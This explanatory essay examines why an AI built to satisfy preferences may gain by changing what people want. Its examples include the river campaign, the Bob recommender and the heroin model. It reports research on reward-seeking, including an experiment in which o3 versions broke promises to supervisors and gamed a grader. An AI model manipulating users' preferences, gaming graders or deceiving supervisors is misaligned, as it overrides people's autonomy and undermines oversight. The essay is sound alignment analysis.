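# Why an AI Asked to Satisfy Human Preferences Might Talk People into Wanting Less, and How Fixing the Outcome in Advance Could Prevent It

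## Changing the world or changing what is wanted

A value-satisfying agent is an AI system whose task is to satisfy people's preferences or values. Suppose a woman asks such an agent to label each of her family's 20,000 photographs with the names of the people in it. The agent can do the labelling by matching faces, checking dates and writing to an aunt about the wedding guests nobody recognises. It can also persuade the woman to want less, by mentioning how seldom anyone opens old pictures and how much nicer a small album would be, until she says that 200 labelled photographs are all she wants. Either way she has everything she is asking for by the end, but the second way leaves 19,800 photographs without names.

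Conversations like this are often harmless and sometimes helpful, since the woman may not have known that half her pictures are duplicates. But an agent whose objective gives both results the same score has no reason to prefer the labelling, and may have some reason to avoid it because it is more work. Moral philosophers found the same problem in theories that equate the good with people getting what they want, and around 2012 a few AI researchers began to ask how to build a system that avoids it.

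### What a person wants, and when they have it

The woman's stated preference is what she says she wants, here the 20,000 labels. Her revealed preference is what her choices show. Economists rely on revealed preferences, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a simple example on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019): if someone is offered a ham and cheese pizza or a bubblegum and pineapple one, we can infer their preference from their choice. This inference can fail when people make mistakes. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, and an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell's answer is to rely on easy cases, where the better option is obvious and nearly anyone who wants it will take it. Heathwood (2019) raises a different doubt in *Which Desires Are Relevant to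 Well-Being?*, which distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, as a disposition to get it, from finding it genuinely attractive. Choices are evidence of that disposition, but people may choose things they don't find attractive.

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, borrows the philosopher Richard Arneson's definition of reflective preferences as those a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. In the photograph case, what the woman says she wants, what she chooses, and what she would want on reflection can all differ. She says she wants every picture labelled, but she only opens the ones of her children, and on reflection she might care most about the oldest prints, whose faces only her mother can still name. An agent can change what she says with a remark,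 and what she chooses by arranging which pictures she sees. Her reflective preference is harder to change, but also much harder to observe.

A preference's conditions of satisfaction are whatever must be true for it to count as met. Under the usual rule, as Zinke states it, a preference that something be so is satisfied exactly when it is so, whether or not the person knows it or feels any fulfilment. The agent therefore can't satisfy the woman's preference by falsely reporting that all the labels are in place, even though the report would please her. But the rule doesn't exclude talking her down to 200 pictures, because the new preference really is satisfied and any accurate count of satisfied preferences would have to include it.

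People seldom state all the conditions of a request. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell imagined a machine asked to fetch coffee at a desert petrol station that has none and is 250 miles from the nearest town. The machine should ask whether tea would do, rather than set off and return ten days later with a cup of coffee. On Russell's account, a request is a small, local sign of a much larger structure of preferences, which the machine knows only in part. A good assistant therefore needs some freedom to go beyond the literal request and to propose changes to it.

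### Utility, reward and targets

To plan, an agent needs its task in a form it can calculate with. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, notes that such a function can express a person's preferences if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers the full archive to the album, the album to a free afternoon, and the free afternoon to the full archive has no utility function, because the full archive would need a higher number than itself.

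A reward function gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and designers train or build the agent to maximise the total. The woman might, for instance, award a point for every batch of labels she approves. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that such an agent may hijack, or "wirehead", its reward function, collecting the points without doing the work they stood for. The paper contrasts this with an agent whose utility function attaches value to states of affairs. That change helps with wireheading, but it does not by itself prevent the agent from persuading people to want less, because what a person wants is also a state of affairs. If the utility function is the share of the woman's wants that come true, the agent can raise it by changing either the world or what she wants.

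If that share is the score, an agent that has labelled 12,000 of the 20,000 photographs scores 0.6. It can raise the score to 1 by labelling the rest or by convincing the woman that only those 12,000 mattered. An agent that maximises takes the option with the highest score, however small the gain over the next best. An agent with a target accepts any option above a set level, say 0.95, and stops there. Targets sound less extreme, and people usually mean something like them when they ask for a job to be done without fuss, but they are hard to write down. Taylor et al. (2016) consider the goal of curing Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic" and report that naive attempts to formalise such goals usually yield objectives that reward unintended behaviour. A target also leaves the loophole in the photograph case open, because persuasion can raise the score above 0.95 as easily as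 it can raise it to 1.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers use the phrase "direction of fit" to describe the asymmetry between wants and beliefs. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells the standard illustration, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his purchases, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective's record doesn't match them, the mistake is in the record. A want is like the list, and a belief is like the record. This gives the rule of thumb that people should change their beliefs to match the world, and the world to match their wants.

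A value-satisfying agent does both jobs. While it is finding out what the woman wants, it is like the detective, and its record should match her preferences. Once it acts, it is like the shopper, and should make the photographs match what she wants. An agent that talks her down to 200 pictures is like a shopper who comes home with half the groceries and crosses the rest off the list. The agent's record of her new preference is accurate, so it still meets the detective's standard. Better knowledge of what people want therefore doesn't solve the problem.

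Sobel and Copp doubt that direction of fit can define belief and desire. In one of their counterexamples, Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers while they are winning and stops wanting them to succeed when they start to lose. Her wish is a real desire while it lasts, yet it changes with the facts as a belief would. Their objections challenge a theory of what desires are, but a rule about what an agent may do with somebody else's desires does not depend on that theory. Sue's case does show that people constantly adjust their wants to the world without any help, so the rule needs a better defence than the claim that wants don't adjust this way.

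### Two readings of "satisfy preferences"

Preference utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most preference satisfaction overall. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagreed about what has value on this view. Österberg defended the satisfaction reading, which places value in "the circumstance that our (intrinsic) desires and preferences be satisfied" (quoted in McNaughton and Garrard's 1996 commentary). An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Rabinowicz defended the object reading, which places value in the things that people prefer.

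His example, which he repeats in a short Swedish version of the argument, Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, is the rainforest. People want it to survive for its own sake. Is it good that they get what they want, or is it good that the forest survives? As long as they want the forest, one happens exactly when the other does. The readings separate when the wants change:

| Outcome | Satisfaction reading | Object reading, tied to the original preference |
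|---|---|---|
| The forest stands; people want it to stand | Good | Good |
| The forest is gone; people want it to stand | No value | No value |
| The forest is gone; people have come to want it gone | Good | No value |
| The forest stands; people have come to want it gone | No value | Good |

Suppose the forest is already gone and an agent cannot bring it back. On the satisfaction reading, the agent can still turn a bad outcome into a good one by moving people from the second row to the third. On the object reading, that move achieves nothing, because both rows lack the forest. Changing what people want could still be useful as a means, for example if people who love forests plant more of them. But the agent no longer has a reason to create an easily satisfied preference just to satisfy it.

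Outside such cases, the two readings can look like the same theory in different words. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, grants that they may agree completely on how well off any given person is, but notes a reviewer's point that they could still differ over prospects that never come about. This exception matters for an agent choosing between plans, because all but one of the futures it compares will never happen.

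Zinke takes the satisfaction reading to its logical conclusion by imagining a "preference adjustment machine". The machine deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and installs the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person now passionately wants it to be even. If everyone were connected to the machine, total satisfaction among existing people would reach its maximum with the rest of the world unchanged. But people also have preferences about their preferences, and most would hate to have a machine rewrite them. Zinke replies that the machine can change those first, starting with the highest-order preference that stands in the way and working down, so that no objection remains when it reaches the ordinary wants. The reply is a little too neat, because it treats a person's consent as one more item to edit,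 but on the satisfaction reading there seems to be nothing wrong with it.

Zinke does not conclude that changing preferences is always wrong. A teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star may be better off if her parents encourage her painting. So Zinke considers the principle that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. A pure preference utilitarian has no grounds for this principle, though most readers will find it sensible. If only satisfaction counts, it cannot matter whether the world changes to fit the preference or the preference changes to fit the world. Anyone defending the principle has to appeal to something else, such as a person's autonomy or authorship of their own wants.

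The object reading removes the incentive to change people's preferences only if the list of valued objects stays fixed. Van Roojen (1996) points out that one could instead let value depend on what the people in each imagined situation would want. The third row of the table would then become good again, and the incentive would return. Rabinowicz rejects this option and explains why with a comparison he credits to Krister Bykvist. A standard, once a metal bar in Paris, fixes what "one metre" means. Rabinowicz's umbrella is a metre long. In an imagined world with a longer bar, people might call the umbrella shorter than a metre, but its length would be the same. Actual preferences fix what is valuable in the same way, even for situations where people want something different.

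Rabinowicz's anchor separates actual preferences from merely possible ones. For a machine that acts over months, the objective must also specify the date of the preferences that count, because preferences the machine produces in June are actual by July. If success depends on the preferences people hold when the result is judged, the standard can change, and the agent may have changed it. A fixed outcome definition states what counts as success in terms that the agent's actions cannot alter. "Every one of these 20,000 photographs carries the right names" is such a definition, but the agent could satisfy "She has all the labels she wants" by persuading her to want fewer.

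Keeping the standard fixed has a drawback that critics of the object reading noticed early. van Roojen observes that the reading can recommend bringing about things that nobody in the situation wants, as in the table's last row, and doubts that a theory with this result is concerned with welfare at all. McNaughton and Garrard deny that it is a form of utilitarianism. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, gives an example that bears on the choice of date. Tom inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. Few people would think that Tom should keep the house because her old preference was stronger.

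The object reading has the advantage of matching what people care about when they want something. Rabinowicz gives the example of a man who wants to understand the theory of relativity. He cares about understanding it, and may be indifferent to the further fact that one of his desires has come true. By the same reasoning, the woman with the photographs wants names on them, rather than agreement between her wishes and her archive.

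### How the concern reached AI

Hibbard raised this issue for AI in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). Hibbard writes that three papers at a conference the year before had used the mathematics of rational agents to analyse how an AI might fail its designers' intentions. Hibbard's design uses models of current humans to assign values to possible futures. The paper won a prize for the best safety paper at its conference and then, by Hibbard's account, was largely forgotten.

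Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on a related problem from 2012 on. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns its values while it is already acting. The agent must start with some values, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. But these initial values guide its actions, which give it many chances to influence the values it learns next.

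The idea reached a wide public with Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Its first principle, as restated in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that the machine's only objective is "to maximize the realization of human preferences". The other two are that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Taken alone, the first principle fits either reading, because it leaves open whether the preferences are the ones people have before the machine acts or after. Hibbard notes that Russell warns in the book against using AI to engineer people's preferences. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell argued that social media algorithms already do this by accident, because maximising clicks leads them to push users gradually towards extremes, where their clicking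 is easier to predict. He presented this as a consequence of what the algorithms optimise, and cited no measurements.

*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a forum post on the book, picks out Russell's question of whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to become a person who prefers B. Hibbard asks nearly the same question about a machine that consults models of present-day people. He wants to know how those people would value futures in which their own values have changed. He calls the question interesting and leaves it open.

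## Why an agent would rather lower a preference than meet it

A river carries 100 units of pollution, and the town beside it asks an AI agent to reduce that to 10. Removing one unit costs 1, so meeting the request costs 90. The agent can also persuade the residents to accept more pollution. A campaign costing 5 would persuade them to accept 60 units, and one costing 30 would persuade them to accept all 100. The agent's objective is to give the town the river it wants at the lowest cost.

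| Plan | Persuasion | Cleaning | Total cost | Pollution left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Persuade the town to accept 60, then clean to 60 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Persuade the town to accept 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

Every plan leaves the town with a river it finds acceptable, and the cheapest plan cleans nothing. The agent has no reason to stop at the 60-unit plan, even though it looks like a fair compromise in which the town lowers its standard somewhat and the agent does some cleaning. Persuading the town to accept 100 units instead of 60 costs another 25 but saves 40 in cleaning.

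Nothing in the example requires the agent to dislike cleaning or to bear the town any ill will. The result follows from five premises:

1. The agent's success depends on a moving standard, here the limit the town accepts when it judges the result.
2. The agent's actions can change that standard.
3. Changing it costs less than meeting it.
4. Nothing else in the objective counts against changing it.
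5. The agent plans far enough ahead to collect the savings.

### Testing the premises

If the outcome were fixed at 10 units, a campaign would only add to the agent's costs, and the cheapest way to succeed would be to spend 90 on cleaning. But designers often have good reasons to let the standard move, as in Russell's example of the coffee errand. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that work with users, includes similar tasks, in which the agent must negotiate an alternative when something is unavailable. In other tasks, the user discovers a preference along the way. A shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes may want them once the agent mentions a pair with them.

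The agent's power to change the standard is also hard to remove. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people form their preferences partly while expressing them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they read about its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. So an agent can change people's answers just by how it asks its questions. Making a choice can itself change what people want, and the paper reports that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. A town whose children swim in the river will probably keep its limit of 10, but a town that copied the figure from a leaflet may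 be easily persuaded to change it. A moving standard would do no harm if the agent's actions could not shift it, but that is difficult to guarantee for an agent that talks to the people it serves.

The agent's choice depends on how much cleaning costs relative to persuasion. Let *c* be the cost of removing one unit of pollution. The full job costs 90*c*, the compromise costs 5 + 40*c*, and the large campaign still costs 30. The agent cleans nothing when *c* is above 0.625, and it chooses the compromise when *c* is between 0.1 and 0.625. It does the full job only when *c* falls below 0.1, a tenth of the original price. Better cleaning technology therefore helps, but better persuasion can cancel the improvement. If both campaigns became ten times cheaper, cleaning would have to cost less than 0.01 a unit before the agent did the full job. Telling the agent to ignore cost doesn't solve the problem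 either. If the cleaning has an 80% chance of working and the campaign has a 90% chance, an agent that only maximizes the chance of ending with a satisfied town will choose the campaign.

Designers could instead penalize the agent for each unit by which it moves the town's limit. If the penalty is below 0.375 per unit, the agent still cleans nothing. Between 0.375 and 0.9 it chooses the compromise, and above 0.9 it cleans the river to 10. The designers would also have to work out how much of any change in the town's opinion the agent caused. And the penalty would apply even to honest help, such as telling the town that its limit of 10 came from a misprint.

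The premise about planning ahead matters mainly when the work is ongoing. Suppose factories upstream keep discharging waste, so that holding the river at 10 costs 3 a month, while the large campaign costs 30 once and has a lasting effect. Over six months, cleaning costs 18, so an agent that looks that far ahead cleans the river. Over two years, cleaning costs 72, so an agent that looks that far ahead runs the campaign instead. All else equal, the agent that looks further ahead does less of what the town originally asked.

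### A model in which the person changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this kind of reasoning. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. Because it has only one reward function, the model cannot represent a person who might come to judge the same step differently.

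A Dynamic Reward MDP supplies one. It consists of

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of world states and $A$ the set of actions, as before. The new element $\Theta$ is a set of "cognitive states" of the person. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers whatever affects how the person evaluates the agent's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the agent's action. Finally, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for a step as a person in state $\theta$ would score it. In the river example, $s$ is the level of pollution and $\theta$ includes the limit the town accepts. Cleaning changes $s$, and campaigning changes $\theta$.

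The designer must now decide which version of the person does the scoring. Under the real-time reward objective, each step counts for whatever the person thinks of it at that moment:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the agent takes into account. The objective's standard can change over time because the agent can affect each later $\theta_t$. The objective is also appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with reward for good results) already use roughly this objective. Such systems usually count clicks or other engagement as reward, and users click according to their tastes at the time. The same researchers compare seven other objectives, including one that scores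 every step by the person's initial preferences.

Their main example concerns Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. At each step, the system either shows him some or does nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, Bob returns to his natural state.

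With a horizon of one step, the system compares 10 with −100 and leaves Bob alone. With two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20, while showing him conspiracy theories both times earns −100 + 100 = 0. With three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories each time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. In general, doing nothing for $H$ steps earns $10H$ and showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns $100H - 200$, so at ten steps the totals are 100 and 800. From three steps onwards, the best plan under real-time reward is to change Bob's preferences immediately and keep them changed. At the start, Bob would object to this plan because he wants the system never to show him such material, whatever he may come to think later.

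Unlike at the river, the system has no laborious task to avoid here. The converted Bob simply gives higher scores than the original Bob. An agent may therefore have a reason to change people even when leaving them alone takes no extra work.

A defender of real-time reward could argue from these numbers that the conversion is good for Bob, since he ends up with 100 rather than 30. Carroll and colleagues answer that this treats points from two different Bobs as comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. The defender might also object that if the original Bob hated the prospect, his −100 should be more negative when more steps are at stake. But then the converted Bob could raise his own scores, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever.

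A second example has exactly the same rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives the nudge a reward of −100, but once she has energy she gives nudges 100 and wants the trainer to keep going. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of what happens to Bob. In the model, an agent maximising real-time reward would change both people, so a designer needs information beyond these rewards to judge whether the influence is bad.

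### What happens over a long horizon

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result that does not depend on Bob's particular rewards. In their definition, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) influences the person if their cognitive states evolve differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy influences the person. The agent need not intend the change, so side effects also count.

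Theorem 1 applies when the person has two possible cognitive states, natural ($\theta_N$) and influenced ($\theta_I$). The model has finitely many states and actions and involves no chance. The person starts as $\theta_N$ in world state $s_0$, and becomes $\theta_I$ only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach. After that there is no way back. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns over an endless run starting from $s$ and $\theta$:

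$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{RT}(\text{first } h \text{ steps}).$$

Let $s'$ be the world state just after the influencing action, and let $\Pi_N$ be the set of policies that never influence the person. If some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_I) - \max_{\pi_N \in \Pi_N} \bar r(\pi_N, s_0, \theta_N) > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

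Suppose the influenced person would give better scores on average, in the long run, than the agent can earn without influencing them. Then an agent that plans far enough ahead does best by influencing them. The proof uses the fact that influencing the person takes a limited number of steps and loses a limited amount of reward. Afterwards the agent gains on average every step, so the total gain eventually exceeds the initial loss.

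If Bob's conversion were permanent, his case would meet the conditions of the theorem. The system would average 100 points per step in the long run if it converted him and 10 if it didn't. The first exposure would put it 110 points behind (−100 instead of 10), but it would gain 90 on each later step and be ahead by the third step. The conclusion would hold even if the gain per step were much smaller than 90, but the horizon would have to be longer.

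The condition can also fail. If the converted Bob gave −100 to everything, the agent would never gain by converting him. The theorem also depends on the influence being permanent, whereas real persuasion often wears off. This doesn't remove the incentive by itself, because Bob reverts to his original preferences as soon as the system stops, so the agent still gains by continuing to influence him. But repeating the persuasion lowers the average that the agent can expect afterwards.

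Building agents that look only a short way ahead prevents some influence, but not all of it. An agent that counts rewards over three steps cannot learn a scheme that takes ten. A short horizon also removes the incentive for slow campaigns, as it did for the river agent that looked ahead six months. But some influence raises reward immediately. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system with a horizon of one step always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, because it does not count the later loss of trust.

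A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But even a system that plans for a whole session has an incentive to show clickbait at the very end, when there are no later steps for the user's disillusionment to affect. Longer planning may also make new strategies worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive use, though Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case, not something they observed.

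Neither a longer nor a shorter horizon is safer in general. In one constructed case, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step for leaving the person alone. If it influences them, it gets −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. From two to five steps it is possible, but leaving the person alone gives more total reward. From six to fifteen steps influence gives more, and from sixteen onwards leaving the person alone does again. To choose a safe horizon, a designer would need to know these rewards for every kind of influence available to the agent.

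### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Theorem 1 is about the policy that scores best under an objective, which training may not produce. In a workshop abstract of the same work, Carroll and colleagues go further and predict that agents trained with current techniques will "systematically attempt to shift our future preferences to make them easier to satisfy". Some researchers deny that we can infer what a trained agent will attempt from what earns reward.

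Alex Turner made the best-known case against it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He describes a person who trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later find out about the button, but nothing in its training has made it seek button presses. It even has a reason to avoid pressing the button, because doing so would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

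Training favours agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner replies that it equally favours agents that seek anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for seeking the goal and seeking red things just as strongly as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who want friends and food.

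In the river example, an agent trained only on cleaning might just clean. It could understand that a campaign would win the town's approval with less effort and still have no interest in running one. But suppose its training also included conversations with residents, some of which ended with them approving a dirtier river. Approval would then strengthen persuasion, as the button strengthened grabbing rubbish, and the agent would not need to think about reward at all. *The behavioral selection model*, a later account of how training shapes AI motivations, states the general principle that training selects for a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes it to be selected. Turner's argument weakens the prediction that agents will look for new ways to win approval, but it does not apply to methods that already won approval in training.

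Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the argument itself in the comments on Turner's essay. An agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world can follow a policy such as "do whatever I expect to earn reward". Christiano expects this policy to outperform "try to complete the task" wherever the two differ, so training should gradually favour it. He thinks an agent would settle on the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition.

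Whether or not training tends to create reward-seekers, the rewards contain no signal against them, because an agent that accurately predicts how its trainers hand out reward can do at least as well as one that cares about the task. Developers can add low-scoring examples in which an agent tampers with the equipment that records approval, but these would not teach the agent to leave the approvers' opinions alone. Turner puts more weight on timing, and suggests keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do to its own values. That is harder when the "button" is a person's opinion and the agent's work is conversation.

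Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes will earn reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Using invented documents, they trained one copy of each version to believe that the automated grader scoring its work rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy to believe the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would earn reward.

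This is fairly direct evidence against the view that reward-seeking is a remote possibility, though it is consistent with much of Turner's argument. Turner had not analysed language models that learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning, and had allowed that training on many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks share. Both points apply to o3. The experiment also involved beliefs about an automated grader, and the model had no chance to change what the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post by the same researchers, gives a small example of reward-seeking. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model returned 4.

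Højmark and colleagues also doubt that more training would reliably remove the tendency. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader's judgments behaves just like a model that shares its developers' aims, so training has nothing to penalise. The river agent's trainers would have the same problem if they scored it only by the town's approval, because residents who have learned to accept 100 units can approve as strongly as residents whose river is clean.

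## What makes a preference easier to satisfy, and when wanting less is a loss

In the river example, "easier" meant cheaper, because the town either accepted the water or did not, and the agent could rank its plans by cost. But most preferences can be partly satisfied. Suppose one plan gives fairly clean water to a town that wants a spotless river, and another gives murky water to a town that has learned to like it murky. To tell which town gets more of what it wants, the agent needs a scale that covers both preferences, and it can't get that scale from anything either town does.

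### Finding a common scale

Suppose a resident gives clean water a utility of 10, murky water 4 and foul water 0. If we add 1,000 to every number, or triple them all, she will make the same choices as before. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this ambiguity unproblematic because it doesn't change the order of her preferences. For many purposes they are right, since an agent that only needs the best plan can use any reward function with the same best plans as the true one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. But the ambiguity matters when the agent can also choose which preferences the resident will have. It must then compare numbers from two different functions, and a different constant can be added to each.

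The constant can determine whether the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If we subtract 200 from both of his scores after conversion, his score for conspiracy theories drops from 100 to −100 and his score for doing nothing drops from −100 to −300. He still wants conspiracy theories at every step, and none of his choices would reveal the change. But converting him now earns −100 per step from start to finish, while leaving him alone earns 10, so the system leaves him alone at every horizon. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the conflict in their example depends on the numbers they picked.

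One way to get rid of the constants is to stretch or shrink every utility function until its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1:

$$v(x) = \frac{u(x) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}.$$

The resident's clean water then scores 1, her murky water 0.4 and her foul water 0, and adding 1,000 to the original numbers or tripling them doesn't change these scores. Economists and philosophers call this the zero-one rule. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that it is the only correct way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied. The forum summary *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* explains his argument. Hausman was comparing different people, but the same arithmetic applies to one person before and after her preferences change.

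Under the zero-one rule, the system has no reason to convert Bob. The original Bob scores doing nothing at 1 and conspiracy theories at 0, and the converted Bob scores them the other way round. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone earns $H$, while converting him earns 0 on the first step and 1 on each later step, for a total of $H - 1$. Unfortunately, the same arithmetic would lead the AI trainer to leave Diana tired on the sofa.

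The agent again has an incentive to change the resident's preferences when it can't reach the top of her original scale. If the best it can provide is murky water, her satisfaction is 0.4 while she prefers clean water and 1 once the agent persuades her to like murky water best. Under the zero-one rule, then, the easier of two preferences for a given agent is the one whose satisfaction it can bring closer to the maximum.

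This definition rests on some large assumptions, including that preferences have a top and a bottom. If someone's utility rises without limit, every option is infinitely far from the top, and Hausman held that comparison is then impossible. Someone also has to decide which outcomes belong on the scale. If we add a poisoned river to the resident's list at −90, murky water rises from 0.4 to 0.94, though she likes it no better than before. The gain from converting her falls from 0.6 to 0.06 because of an outcome that may never happen.

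The rule also gives every fully satisfied preference a score of 1, whether it is a mild liking or a lifelong passion, so an agent can swap one for the other without lowering its score. Hausman thought the rule unfair but also the only one available, so he concluded that well-being cannot consist in getting what one prefers. In a reply to Hausman, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub rejects his claim that no other rule exists and adds that his reasoning would also undermine other plausible theories of the good.

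### The heroin model

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Heroin model* describes an agent that manipulates people even though it treats their preferences as a fixed fact to discover. A designer might build such an agent hoping to avoid the comparisons above.

The agent can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways: they strongly seek heroin, seek it, are indifferent to it, avoid it or strongly avoid it. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but the agent uses them as evidence of what the person wants. The person will strongly seek more heroin if the agent forces it on them, and will avoid it otherwise.

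The agent considers five simple utility functions, one for each response. U(++) belongs to someone who strongly wants heroin, U(−) to someone who mildly wants to avoid it, and so on. It also considers compound functions, in which the person's attitude depends on what the agent does. Someone with U(++,−) strongly wants heroin if the agent has forced it on them, and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Five attitudes in each of two situations make 25 pairs, but five of these pairs repeat the same attitude and match the simple functions, so only 20 are new.

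| Utility function | Value of forcing heroin | Value of not forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| U(++) | 2 | −2 |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 |
| U(−−) | −2 | 2 |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 |

At first the agent knows little about people, but it has the sensible opinion that they dislike heroin. It gives U(−−) and U(−) a probability of 45% each and spreads the remaining 10% over everything else. The best case for forcing would put that whole 10% on U(++). Even then, the expected values would be

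$$E(\text{force}) = 0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15,$$

$$E(\text{not force}) = 0.45(2) + 0.45(1) + 0.1(-2) = 1.15.$$

The ignorant agent leaves the person alone.

Suppose that the agent learns exactly how people behave before it acts. It assumes that people are rational and that their responses therefore always match their utility functions. U(++,−) is the only function on its list that fits a rational person who strongly seeks heroin after the agent forces it on them and mildly avoids it otherwise. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and not forcing it is worth 1, so the agent forces it.

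The mistake is assuming that the person is rational. Armstrong's corrected model, written μ′ in *Heroin model*, assumes instead that forced heroin overwrites what the person wanted. Anyone forced to take it would then seek more, whatever they had wanted before, so the agent can't learn their original preference from that behavior. It can learn only from people it has left alone, who mildly avoid heroin. With Armstrong's starting probabilities, the agent would then be at least 82% sure of U(−). Forcing heroin would be worth at most −0.45, and not forcing it would be worth 1.

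More observation can't lead the agent from the wrong assumption to the right one, because the person would behave the same way whether the drug replaced their wants or they always had a want with a condition attached. The agent's vague belief that heroin is bad protected the person until the agent gained accurate knowledge of human behaviour. Armstrong concludes that such an agent behaves worse as it gets better at predicting people.

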